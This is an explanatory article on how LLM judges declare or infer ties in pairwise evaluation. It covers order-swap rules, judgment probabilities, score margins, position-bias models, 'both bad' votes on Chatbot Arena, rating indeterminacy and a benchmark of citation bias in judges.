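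However, judges don't always overuse ties. GPT-5 rarely used its tie option in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, and GPT-4o-mini never chose a tie in Yagubyan's experiment. With these judges, too few ties may be a bigger concern than too many.

A prompt can make it harder for the judge to evade a choice by defining a tie narrowly, as Guan and Du do, or by stating how small a difference still counts. Stricter or looser instructions can change the tie rate considerably. The prompt can also require notes and quotations before any verdict, so that a tie takes as much work as a choice. This seems to help against outside influence too. When Tapwal and colleagues added the misleading labels, Mistral-7B's tie rate under structured chain-of-thought fell from 71.0% to 7.6%, and it chose the first summary 920 times and the second four times. Under Proof-Before-Preference,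 its tie rate stayed at about 82%.

A prompt can only change how readily a judge picks a winner, and can't give it abilities it lacks. If a judge can't follow the argument in one of two proofs, a strong warning against careless ties will only turn its tie into a guess.

Evaluators also cannot predict exactly how a change of wording will affect the verdicts. Yagubyan tried two differently worded prompts for the same decision, with the same three verdicts allowed. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in five of twenty cases.

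Asking the judge to justify a tie doesn't settle whether the tie was honest, because the explanation may not reflect the real reason. Tapwal and colleagues found that judges substantially rewrote their explanations when the labels changed, even when their verdicts stayed the same.

A better check is to include pairs for which the evaluator already knows the right verdict. Tapwal and colleagues ran two such tests, though they do not specify the prompting scheme for either. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called ties at least 97.6% of the time. When one summary came from a language model and the other from extraction software, the judges always named a winner, and they chose the language model's summary at least 97% of the time. Both tests are easy, so a judge that calls a tie whenever a comparison is hard could still pass them. To detect such a judge, the evaluator needs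 pairs with a small difference that people have already confirmed, like those Zhao and colleagues used.

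## The case for inferring ties from scores and repeated verdicts

As the studies above show, how often a judge declares a tie depends heavily on the judge and the prompt. Supporters of inferred ties therefore give little weight to declared ties and look at the judge's scores and repeated verdicts instead. A judge that really prefers response A should choose it in either position and when asked again, and give it a clearly higher score. If it doesn't, the evaluator records a tie, using the same rule for every judge.

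### Asking in both orders

The order-swap rule needs only two calls to the judge. The evaluator shows response A first in one call and response B first in the other. If both verdicts name the same response, that response wins, and if they differ, the evaluator records a tie. The baseline method in *TrustJudge*, described above, used this rule.

Suppose a judge picks A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. If the two calls are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

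| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Probability | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | A wins |
| B | B | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% | B wins |
| A | B | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | Tie |
| B | A | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | Tie |

The evaluator records a tie 66% of the time, although the judge picks A 60% of the time on average. Nearly all of these ties come from the judge picking whichever response comes first. A judge with the same average preference for A but no position bias would produce a tie 48% of the time.

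The rule can also miss real ties. If a judge has no preference or position bias and chooses at random, it will name the same response twice for half of all equal pairs, and the evaluator would record a winner for each of those pairs.

At temperature zero, the judge in the example always gives its most likely answer, which is A when A comes first and B when B comes first. The result is therefore always a tie, which hides the judge's lean towards A.

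How much the lost lean matters depends on how the evaluator counts ties. If the calls are random and a tie counts as half a win, A's expected score is 27% plus half of 66%, or 60%, so over many such pairs the half-wins restore the judge's average lean. If the evaluator drops the ties instead, A wins 27 of every 34 remaining verdicts, or 79%, which greatly overstates the preference.

### Repeating the question

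More verdicts give a better estimate of how far the judge leans toward one response. The evaluator can ask the same question many times, half with each order of the responses, and call a tie if the split is close to even, for example if response A gets between 40% and 60% of the verdicts.

This is unreliable with few repeats. With ten verdicts, a judge that picks A 70% of the time still lands in the tie band 34% of the time, and a judge with no preference lands outside it equally often. With fifty verdicts, these error rates fall to 8% and 12%.

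The method also assumes that a judge without a real preference will change its verdict when the comparison is repeated, but many judges don't. A pair falls inside the 40–60% band only if its flip rate is at least 40%, and most pairs in Yagubyan's experiment had far lower rates. This rule would count them as wins, even where the judge gave the two responses almost the same score.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

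A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, but most evaluators keep only the answer it prints. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can estimate how strongly the judge prefers one response by calling it once with the responses in each order. For the judge above, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for A average to 0.6, and the evaluator then decides whether 60 to 40 is close enough to call a tie. Under the narrow tie band that Xu and colleagues used, A would win.

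Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured what evaluators lose by keeping only the judge's printed answer. They used GPT-4o and three small open models as judges, on RewardBench and on human-labelled pairs from MT-Bench. For each judgment, they compared the mode, the most likely answer, with the mean, which weights every possible answer by its probability. In their example, a judge's most likely score for each of two short stories is 5 out of 5, so the stories tie under the mode, but the mean scores are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story wins under the mean.

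The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. When the judge scored each response separately, ties explained most of the difference. These are the results on RewardBench with scores from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, where a tie earns half a point:

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using the most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy using the mean score | 88.0% | 79.3% |
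| Pairs tied on the most likely score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those tied pairs | 72% | 69% |

For GPT-4o, getting 72% instead of 50% on 17% of the pairs accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points. Even on a longer scale, from 1 to 99, the most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama. Rounding the mean to a whole number on that scale left only 3% and 7% tied.

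Wang and colleagues also compared the order-swap rule with averaging. Llama-3.1-8B judged each pair of responses in both orders and could call them equal. Combining its most likely verdicts from the two orders gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods give the same result when the verdicts match, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order. On those pairs, the judge was usually more confident when it picked the better response.

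However, turning every lean into a win can increase squared error, which penalises confident mistakes. A tie counts as a prediction of 0.5 and always has an error of 0.25, so naming a winner reduces the error only if that choice is right more than 75% of the time. When Wang and colleagues named winners after averaging the probabilities, the error rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the mean as a number, without rounding it to a win or a tie, lowered the error to between 0.207 and 0.222, with an accuracy of 73.2%.

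Every pair in the accuracy tests had a labelled winner, so a tie could never be fully right. The results show that inferred ties can discard real preferences, but not how often the tied responses are equally good.

Written reasoning makes the probabilities harder to use. On RewardBench, the average spread of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. After writing an argument for A, the judge is almost certain to choose A, even if it could just as easily have argued for B. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore use the probabilities only when the judge answers directly. When it reasons first, they collect several complete answers and count the verdicts, which takes more computation but allows for different lines of argument.

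Maia Polo and colleagues also address how wide the tie band should be. Their model, like the earlier one of bold and cautious judges, treats a tie as the range between two limits, and lets people and AI judges have different limits. With a small set of human labels, the evaluator can estimate the human limits and correct the judge's probabilities to match. They report that their corrections brought six judges closer to human ratings, including votes from Chatbot Arena.

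### Setting a margin between scores

If the judge scores responses separately, the evaluator can call a tie whenever two scores differ by no more than a set margin. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three margins. AI agents rebuilt 1,000 scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, and GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100. Human annotators compared slides in pairs and called ties in 1,280 of 4,270 comparisons.

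The test measured three-way accuracy, the share of all pairs on which the judge matches the human verdict when "tie" is one of three labels. Accuracy was 51.2% with a margin of 0, 52.6% with a margin of 2 points and 50.9% with a margin of 5.

Raising the margin from 0 to 5 barely changes the total number of matches with the annotator, but it changes which judgments match. When the annotator named a winner, the judge gave that slide the higher score 72.4% of the time, which is about 2,165 matches. With a margin of 0, the total was about 2,186 matches, so the judge's scores were equal for only about 20 of the 1,280 human ties. With a margin of 5, the judge matched at least 500 of the human ties but lost about 500 correct winners. The best margin depends on whether missing a tie or missing a winner does more harm.

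Small gaps between scores told Fan and colleagues little about which slide a person would prefer. The next table covers only comparisons in which the annotator named a winner:

| Gap between the two scores | Agreement, one scoring run | Agreement, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

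The 46.7% is below chance probably because it includes equal scores, which can't match a winner. Small gaps are uninformative partly because scores vary randomly between runs. GPT-5.4's scores for the same slide typically varied by about three points, so rescoring the slides could easily reverse a two-point gap.

Fan and colleagues conclude that gaps under two points reflect ties between slides of equal quality. The table doesn't establish that, because a person preferred one of the slides in every comparison it covers. The slides may have differed in ways that the judge missed. But some of the human preferences may have been weak, since annotators who judged the same pair agreed only 59.1% of the time.

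A margin that suits one judge may not suit another. When Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 scored the same slides with the same criteria, Qwen's average scores for the ten systems in the study spanned 22 points and GPT-5.4's spanned 17, so a two-point difference is relatively smaller on Qwen's scale. Tie calibration avoids guessing the margin by setting it from labelled data.

### Modelling position bias and ties together

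The order-swap rule treats any conflict between the two orders as a tie. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, instead estimate how much of the conflict comes from position bias. Their model gives each pair of responses two numbers: *θ*, which measures the lean towards A, and *τ*, which measures how likely a tie is. The probabilities of the three verdicts are

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{\tau}}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}$$

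where *Z* is the sum of the three numerators. Each AI judge also has a position bias, *β*. The model adds *β* to *θ* when A comes first and subtracts it when B comes first. If *θ* and *τ* are both zero, an unbiased judge gives each verdict a third of the time. A judge with a *β* of 2 picks the first response 87% of the time and calls a tie only 12% of the time.

One pair of verdicts isn't enough to separate the bias from the lean, but the bias is the same for every pair, so it shows up as a pattern across many of them. For the judge in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the model gives a *θ* of 0.34 and a *β* of 0.76. With the bias removed, the judge would pick A 66% of the time, which is higher than the simple average of 60% because the model works with log odds.

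For human raters, the model instead uses a table of probabilities showing how often each rater reports a win, a loss or a tie when the underlying verdict is something else. It then gives each pair probabilities for A, B and a tie rather than a single label.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that if raters must always name a winner, evaluators can't infer from their choices how often they would have called a tie. A 60–40 split could come from raters who always have a preference, or from raters who would prefer A 30% of the time, prefer B 20% of the time and call a tie 50% of the time. In a simulation that replaced each tie with a random winner, the estimated probability of a tie was still about 0.1 too low after 1,000 comparisons. The error disappeared when the tie labels were kept. A rule that turns near-even splits into ties therefore relies on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the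 choices alone, which is a reason to collect a judge's ties even for someone who distrusts them.

The model found the simulated biases only approximately. It estimated a bias of 0 as 0.01, but a bias of 2.0 as 1.40.

To test on real data, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of news summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The human ties here are also inferred. Each person rated the summaries on four qualities, and the researchers recorded a tie when that person's average ratings for the two summaries were equal, which happened in 14.7% of the human verdicts.

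Adding verdicts from GPT-4o-mini raised the model's accuracy in predicting an expert's withheld verdicts from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered its accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' verdicts from 68.9% to 42.3%. GPT-4o-mini's standards were closer to the experts' than to the crowdworkers', and including its verdicts changed the model's estimates of each person's reliability.

The model also tended to be less certain about pairs that people disagreed on. On a scale from 0 to 1.10, disagreement averaged 0.42 for the 20% of pairs with the most certain predictions and 0.84 for the 20% with the least certain. The three groups in between hardly differed. This doesn't show that the model can identify equal responses, because eight people who all call a tie don't disagree at all.

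### When consistency misleads

The same study shows how badly the order-swap rule can fail with a biased judge. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges compare the summaries in both orders, at a temperature of zero:

| Judge | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times | Estimated *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 |
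| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 |

They don't give the total number of pairs for this comparison. If it was the same 1,000 as in their main experiments, the rule would turn these conflicts into tie rates of about 11%, 30% and 80%. The quality of the summaries can't explain that range. Claude-Haiku-4.5 would appear to judge the summaries in most pairs equally good, when it was mainly choosing the second one it saw.

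A biased judge can even look good at recognising ties. If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 95% of the time, the order-swap rule correctly records a tie for about 90% of equal pairs. For an unbiased judge that chooses at random, the rule records a tie for only 50%. A test that includes only equal pairs would therefore wrongly rank the biased judge higher, even though it will do much worse on pairs with a real difference.

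The opposite error is harder to notice. A judge that always prefers the longer of two equally good responses will choose it in both orders and on every repeat, with a high probability each time, and may well score it higher too. All four procedures would record a clear win. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model corrects only for position and that length can also affect judgments. A judge less capable than the models it assesses can be just as consistent if it always prefers the more confident response.

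Swapping the order of the responses and repeating the comparison expose only order-dependent biases and random variation, not a judge's other biases. Inferred ties therefore need to be checked against human-verified pairs, just as declared ties do.

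## The case for separating "both acceptable", "both bad" and "cannot tell"

A tie, whether declared or inferred, shows only that neither response won. People who use the verdict usually have to act on it, and the right action depends on why there was no winner. Supporters of more detailed verdicts therefore want the judge to report whether both responses are acceptable, both are bad, or it cannot tell.

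Suppose a shop has a model draft two replies to each customer, and a judge compares them before the shop sends one. Three customers ask about returning headphones:

| The two replies | Fuller verdict | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the correct 30-day deadline in different words | Both acceptable | Keep both and send either |
| Both promise a refund that the shop's policy rules out | Both bad | Reject both and have the model try again |
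| One allows returns of sale items, the other doesn't, and the judge hasn't seen the policy | Cannot tell | Ask a stronger judge or a member of staff |

If the judge can report a tie but not which kind, and the software then picks a reply at random, the first customer gets a good answer, the second gets a wrong one, and the third has an even chance of either. The shop could instead send every tie to its staff, but if 300 of 1,000 comparisons end in ties and the judge is undecided in only 40 of them, the staff would have to read 300 pairs rather than 40.

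"Both acceptable" and "both bad" rate each response against a standard, while "A", "B" and "tie" compare the responses with each other. For example, two explanations of the sum from 1 to 100 can both be acceptable even though one is slightly clearer. A judge that can choose only one label would have to leave out either its preference or whether the responses meet the standard. It's better to ask separately which response is better, if either, and whether each one is good enough, and to allow "cannot tell" as an answer to either question.

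### What Chatbot Arena does with "both are bad"

On Chatbot Arena, human voters can choose either response, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), also tells people that they needn't vote if they are unsure. The site has a separate label for two bad responses but none for two good ones, and undecided voters may leave no record. If people tend to skip the hardest comparisons, the published votes will make the models look easier to tell apart than they are.

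The ratings have not always distinguished a tie from "both are bad". In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the site's leaderboard page from 2024 or earlier, a user quoted some of the rating code, which gave each model half a win for either vote.

It is less clear how Arena counts "both are bad" votes now, because its *FAQ* doesn't explain this. According to the FAQ, the ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model and use only votes that people cast before they learn the models' names. Outsiders can look for the answer in the ranking code released as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which the company says is behind all its leaderboards. Arena also reports in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) that it has logged every change of method publicly since July 2025.

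The distinction adds little to a Bradley–Terry rating, which estimates only the gap between two models. A voter who rejects both responses gives no information about that gap. One user in the older discussion suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models, which would add a fixed opponent for every model to beat. But this opponent would also need some losses, and a vote for response A doesn't show whether A was good enough to beat it.

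The operator could instead publish the share of each model's comparisons that end in "both are bad". That share would depend on the model's opponents, since one good response is enough to prevent the vote.

An NVIDIA comparison tool, also for human annotators, offers more choices. Annotators can use a five-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle. They can instead mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair. An annotator who marks both as bad doesn't record which was worse, so the tool has the single-list problem described above.

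### When more than one label is reasonable

A judge may also be undecided because the criteria have several valid readings, so it can consider more than one label correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and studies what happens when evaluators ignore it. The experiments use ratings of single outputs, such as whether a summary is fluent, rather than comparisons of two responses.

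Suppose a rater has to decide whether the comment "Your argument is rubbish, but thanks for trying" is toxic. The instructions don't specify whether rudeness about an argument counts. She thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, but the form accepts only one label, so she picks "no". Another rater with the same view picks "yes", so the two appear to disagree when they don't.

Guerdan and colleagues call this procedure forced choice. Their use of the term is broader than its use in pairwise comparison, because it covers any task that allows only one label, even if "tie" is an option. "Single-label rating" is clearer here. Their alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. The rater in the example would mark both "yes" and "no".

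The model behind the study treats a single label as a choice from the rater's response set:

$$O = F\theta$$

Here *θ* lists how often raters hold each possible response set, *F* gives the probability that each set leads to each label, and *O* is the resulting mix of single labels. Two groups can have the same *O* with very different *θ*, as an example in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates:

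| Rater | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Label picked when both are reasonable | Single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40% yes, 60% no |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40% yes, 60% no |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50% yes, 50% no |

Judge W interprets the items exactly as people do and differs only in how it picks a label when both labels are reasonable. Judge Z interprets the items very differently, but an evaluator who compares only the single labels will choose it because its labels match people's perfectly.

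### How much worse the chosen judge can be

The published study tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance, factual consistency and fluency. The researchers chose judges by different measures of agreement with people, then checked how well those judges did two jobs. The first was filtering, where the judge should allow and block the same outputs as people would. The second was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a model's outputs that are toxic. Judges chosen by single-label agreement did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by agreement on response sets.

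In the earlier version, which used eight judges, the researchers ran each judge ten times per item, using both instructions to pick one label and instructions to pick all that apply. They then estimated how often a judge that picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this figure ranged from 10% to 53% across judges, so the same single label often had a different meaning depending on which judge gave it.

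One of the worst choices of judge was also on the fluency task. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people best on one measure of single-label agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. On other tasks, the usual measures did not lead to a worse choice. For example, when the task was to decide whether a statement follows from a text, the same judge came first on a standard agreement score and on the estimation test.

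An important weakness of these results is that nobody collected response sets from people. The datasets contained only single labels, with three to 100 human ratings per item. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the response sets by assuming that some fraction of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied that fraction over the range they had measured in the judges. When the fraction was small, the best single-label measure did nearly as well as response sets. The gap widened once the fraction reached about 20% to 30%. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how bad the choice of judge can get, and the real loss depends on how people would have filled in the sets.

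Evaluators may need to collect response sets for only a small number of items. In the simulation, one or two hundred items with both a response set and a single label from human raters were enough to correct the remaining single labels almost fully.

### What carries over to pairs

Guerdan and colleagues note that their framework also fits comparisons with the labels "win", "tie" and "lose", but they ran no experiments on pairs, so the 31% and the ranking of the judges can't be carried over to pairwise comparisons.

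The same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose response A is brief, response B is thorough, and the prompt doesn't indicate which the user wants. A rater could reasonably mark both "A is better" and "B is better". This differs from a tie because one response is clearly better on either reading of the prompt. The developer should find out what the user wants or rewrite the criteria. A stronger judge wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the responses.

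A response set of this kind still doesn't separate two good responses from two bad ones, because it covers only how they compare. To separate them, the judge has to rate each response as acceptable or not. The study also used ratings of single outputs, so its warning applies more directly to these ratings than to preferences. A lenient judge and a strict one may agree about what a response contains and still label it differently.

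Judging responses in pairs makes this worse. If a fifth of responses could reasonably be called either acceptable or unacceptable, and responses are paired at random, 36% of pairs will contain at least one such response.

For pairwise comparisons, the study recommends including a tie option with an unambiguous definition. That would help people and AI judges use the label the same way, but it also supports the simpler view that one well-defined tie is enough. Any gain from separating the three verdicts would come from acting on them differently, as the shop does, and the study didn't test that.

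### Agreement and sparse data

Extra labels lower agreement between raters. If one rater would choose "both acceptable" and another "both bad", a single tie label makes them appear to agree. Splitting the label reveals their disagreement, but it also gives raters more chances to make mistakes or interpret the labels differently.

Adding labels also spreads the data more thinly. Three labels allow seven possible response sets, while five, such as "A", "B", "both acceptable", "both bad" and "cannot tell", allow 31. Guerdan and colleagues used summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5, which also allows 31 sets, but they had only eight ratings per summary. They therefore reduced the scale to two labels, counting a 4 or 5 as positive. An evaluator can also merge labels whenever a calculation doesn't need them all, but can't split a tie label after collecting the votes.

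In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for that choice on a site run by the company Atla, where people voted on the verdicts of AI judges. A member of Atla's staff objected that A, B and tie already cover every case without overlap, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good", "both mediocre" and so on. Another user had complained that voters had no way to penalise the judges when both gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to a response that deserved a 2.

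The three labels cover every answer to the question of which is better, but the user wanted to answer a different question. Asking separately whether each verdict was acceptable would address the complaint without adding more and more labels to the vote.

### Acceptable by what standard

"Acceptable" has no fixed meaning until someone states what a response must do. LMArena leaves this to the voters, who judge responses by their own standards. That makes sense for a site that collects personal preferences, but two people can agree on every fault in a pair of responses and still vote differently. Voters may also expect more as models improve, so a change in the share of "both are bad" votes over several years would be hard to interpret.

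An AI judge's prompt has to supply the standard. The shop might accept a reply only if it matches the written policy and answers the customer's question. Even then, some replies will be borderline, and the shop has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. If 60% of careful readers would accept a reply, it passes at a 50% cut-off and fails at 70%. Guerdan and colleagues treat such cut-offs as policy decisions, because data on agreement can't determine how serious a bad reply would be.

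A modest standard may also stop being useful with strong models. If nearly every response passes, the judge will label nearly every pair "both acceptable", and the evaluator won't learn which response the judge finds slightly better without also asking for a preference.

### Judges that don't know they can't tell

"Cannot tell" is useful only if the judge can detect when a comparison is beyond its ability, and it may fail to do so. If it overlooks a flaw, it has no basis for reporting doubt and will probably call the response acceptable, as GPT-4 did with wrong maths answers in Zheng and colleagues' test.

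A judge can also answer "cannot tell" too readily. Peirce and Jastrow guessed better than chance even when they reported zero confidence, and a judge that answers "cannot tell" may likewise be able to make a useful guess.

The evaluator can check for both faults by using pairs whose winner is known and asking the judge for its best guess whenever it answers "cannot tell". Suppose the judge is right on 85% of the pairs it decides. If its guesses on the other pairs are right 55% of the time, it is using the label for hard cases, and it makes sense to send those to a stronger judge or a person. If the guesses are also right 85% of the time, the judge is withholding verdicts on pairs it can decide just as accurately. But a stronger judge isn't always available, and a person may need hours to check a single proof.

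The same test should include pairs in which one response has a hidden flaw near the limit of what the judge can detect. The key measure is how often the judge calls both responses acceptable, because in normal use nobody would look at those pairs again.

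## Do judges call ties where the responses are equal?

A tie option is useful only if the judge uses it mainly on pairs of responses that are equal or nearly equal. Testing this requires pairs whose true relation is already known. Zhao and colleagues published a benchmark of such pairs, TraceJudgeBench, in September 2026. Some pairs are equal by design, some differ so slightly that people could barely tell them apart, and some have a difference that people confirmed.

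In each pair, one response looks better sourced than the other because it carries source titles, citation markers or quoted snippets. Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining several facts, and most of the others from FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial data. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash judged the pairs in both orders and could always answer "Tie". Zhao and colleagues varied how firmly the prompt warned the judges not to be swayed by citations:

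| Prompt | What it asks of the judge |
|---|---|
| L0 | Choose the better response, or a tie if they are equally good |
| L1 | The same, but don't prefer a response just because it looks sourced |
| L2 | Ignore citation format, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information |
| L3 | Judge correctness first, and if that is equal, let fuller support or more specific reasoning decide |
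| L4 | Call a tie if both final answers are correct and the same, even if one response has fuller support |

### Equal answers, one with citations

One HotpotQA question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both responses answer yes and give the same evidence that the two men were American. One response then adds a citation block that repeats the same sentences. Zhao and colleagues count a tie as the right verdict because the block contains nothing new.

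Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 85.8% of its verdicts on these HotpotQA pairs and called a tie in the other 14.2%. Claude chose it 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek 47.2%, and nearly all their other verdicts were ties. No judge chose the version without citations more than 0.3% of the time. Random noise from a forced choice between equal responses doesn't explain these results, because the judges could have called a tie and nearly all their errors favored the version with citations.

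Claude and DeepSeek called a tie every time they compared two identical responses, in 1,200 and 400 comparisons respectively. GPT-5.5 didn't take this test. When the added text was only filler, all three judges chose the shorter version at least 92% of the time, so extra length doesn't explain their preference for citations. Versions with only source titles or labels added won 58.8% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, 28.2% of Claude's and 9.5% of DeepSeek's.

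These verdicts may not all have been wrong. Under L0, judges decide which response is better overall, and a reader who wants to check an answer may reasonably prefer one that names its sources. Zhao and colleagues accept that citations matter when the evaluator cares about traceability. They also had two people label 200 pairs with more natural differences in how the responses showed their evidence, and both called 183 of them equivalent. But "equivalent" meant that the final answers matched and were equally correct, so one response could still have been more useful.

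Strict prompts almost eliminated the preference, and all three judges called ties on 99.8% to 100% of the equivalent pairs. On a test with only equal pairs, that would look like a complete success.

### Differences that people hardly saw

In the 100 "soft" pairs, both responses have the same final answer and the same main evidence, but the one without citations gives a slightly more specific explanation. Two annotators judged the pairs without knowing which response was supposed to be better. Both preferred the more specific response in only one pair, and at least one of them called a tie in 96.

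Under L0, GPT-5.5 chose the more generic response, the one with citations, in 50.5% of its verdicts. Under L2 and L3, the three judges called ties 93% to 99.5% of the time, much as people did. Zhao and colleagues see these ties as a sign of good calibration, but add that the agreement doesn't prove it, since a judge that always called a tie would have matched people just as well.

The L1 results cast some doubt on whether these pairs are equal. GPT-5.5 called a tie in 78.5% of its verdicts and Claude in 80.5%. In the rest, both judges always chose the response that Zhao and colleagues had designed to be slightly better over the more generic one. The judges may have detected a real difference that the annotators missed or thought too small to count. They may also have picked up on the wording of the weaker responses, which were produced from fixed templates. A human tie shows that people had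 no clear preference, but it doesn't establish that the responses are equal.

### A gap that people confirmed

The 100 "moderate" pairs are the main test of resolution. In one, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, and both responses correctly answer Coahuila, Mexico. The response without citations explains that these descendants are the Mascogos. The other mentions only the Mascogos, so the reader can't see why the answer follows. The annotators agreed on every pair, preferring the more complete response in 91 and calling the other nine ties.

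Zhao and colleagues also ran two smaller open models on these pairs. The table gives the percentage of verdicts for the more complete response:

| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 91 | 71.5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 43 | 52 |

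Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties. The judges hardly ever chose the weaker response.

The collapse at L4 measures how well judges follow the rubric. Under L4, judges must call a tie when the final answers match and may not prefer a response for its fuller support. The final answers in a moderate pair always match, so the correct verdict under L4 is always a tie. GPT-5.5 followed this instruction 98% of the time, and Gemma only 48%. Gemma appears to have the best resolution because it complied least.

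L3 is more informative because it tells the judge to use fuller support to break a tie. It also resembles what an evaluator might write to stop a judge from rewarding polish. GPT-5.5 handled it almost perfectly, but Claude called ties in 28.5% of its verdicts and Gemma in 57%.

Which judge does better under the same prompt can depend on the task. Zhao and colleagues made 50 similar pairs from FinQA, in which one response leaves out part of the calculation, such as the number it divides by. Under L3, Claude chose the complete calculation 94% of the time and DeepSeek only 46%, although DeepSeek had done better than Claude on HotpotQA. An evaluator who picked the judge with fewer unwanted ties on one task would have picked the worse judge for the other.

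Claude's judgments on FinQA depended more on the rule about what may break a tie than on small changes in wording. With a rephrased L3, Claude chose the response with the complete calculation 91% of the time and never called a tie. With a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched, it called a tie 100% of the time.

### Which pairs got the ties

A tie rate alone doesn't show whether a judge called ties on the right pairs. Zhao and colleagues measure this with tie precision, the share of a judge's ties that people also called ties. Under L3, Claude called ties on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs with a tie precision of 0.119, so people had also called ties on about five of them. On the other 37, both annotators preferred the more complete response.

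Five matches is close to what chance would give. People called ties on nine of the 100 pairs, so a judge that picked 42 pairs at random would match about four of them. DeepSeek called 33 ties and also matched about five, where chance would give three. With so few human ties, neither result is good evidence that the judges called ties on the pairs that people found equal.

The 28.5% tie rate is consistent with 42 tied pairs because it is a share of verdicts, not pairs. Claude judged each pair twice, once in each order, and 28.5% of the 200 verdicts is 57 ties. If a pair counts as tied when either verdict is a tie, Claude must have tied 15 pairs in both orders, which makes 30 ties, and 27 pairs in only one order, which makes the other 27.

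On those 27 pairs, Claude chose the more complete response in the other order, as it had in all 200 verdicts under L0. So it could tell these responses apart, but the stricter prompt made it less willing to choose between them. In terms of the earlier model of bold and cautious judges, L3 widened the range of differences that Claude calls a tie, with no sign that it reduced Claude's ability to detect them.

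The prompt did help on the nine pairs that people had called ties. Claude named a winner on all nine under L0 and called about five of them ties under L3. But under L3 it also stopped agreeing with people on 37 pairs where it had agreed before.

### A repair that takes two calls

Zhao and colleagues tried to preserve real differences between responses while keeping judges from rewarding citations. Their method, TRACE, uses two calls. The first turns both responses into plain records with fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them, any missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining doubts. The records leave out source titles and citation marks. The second call compares the records without seeing the original responses.

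On the moderate HotpotQA pairs, the five judges chose the more complete response in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts and never chose the weaker one. On FinQA, the three commercial judges reached 98% to 100%. With two-call judging, the judges still called a tie on every equivalent pair that Zhao and colleagues tested. An earlier version recorded only what mattered for correctness, so it could lose the difference in quality along with the citations.

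The method uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices.

It also has a confound, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. One field of the record is for missing or weakened support, which is what makes the weaker response in a moderate pair worse. The first call may therefore do much of the judging, and the second may only have to check which record lists a fault. The high recovery doesn't show which call is responsible, or whether the method would help with flaws that have no field of their own.

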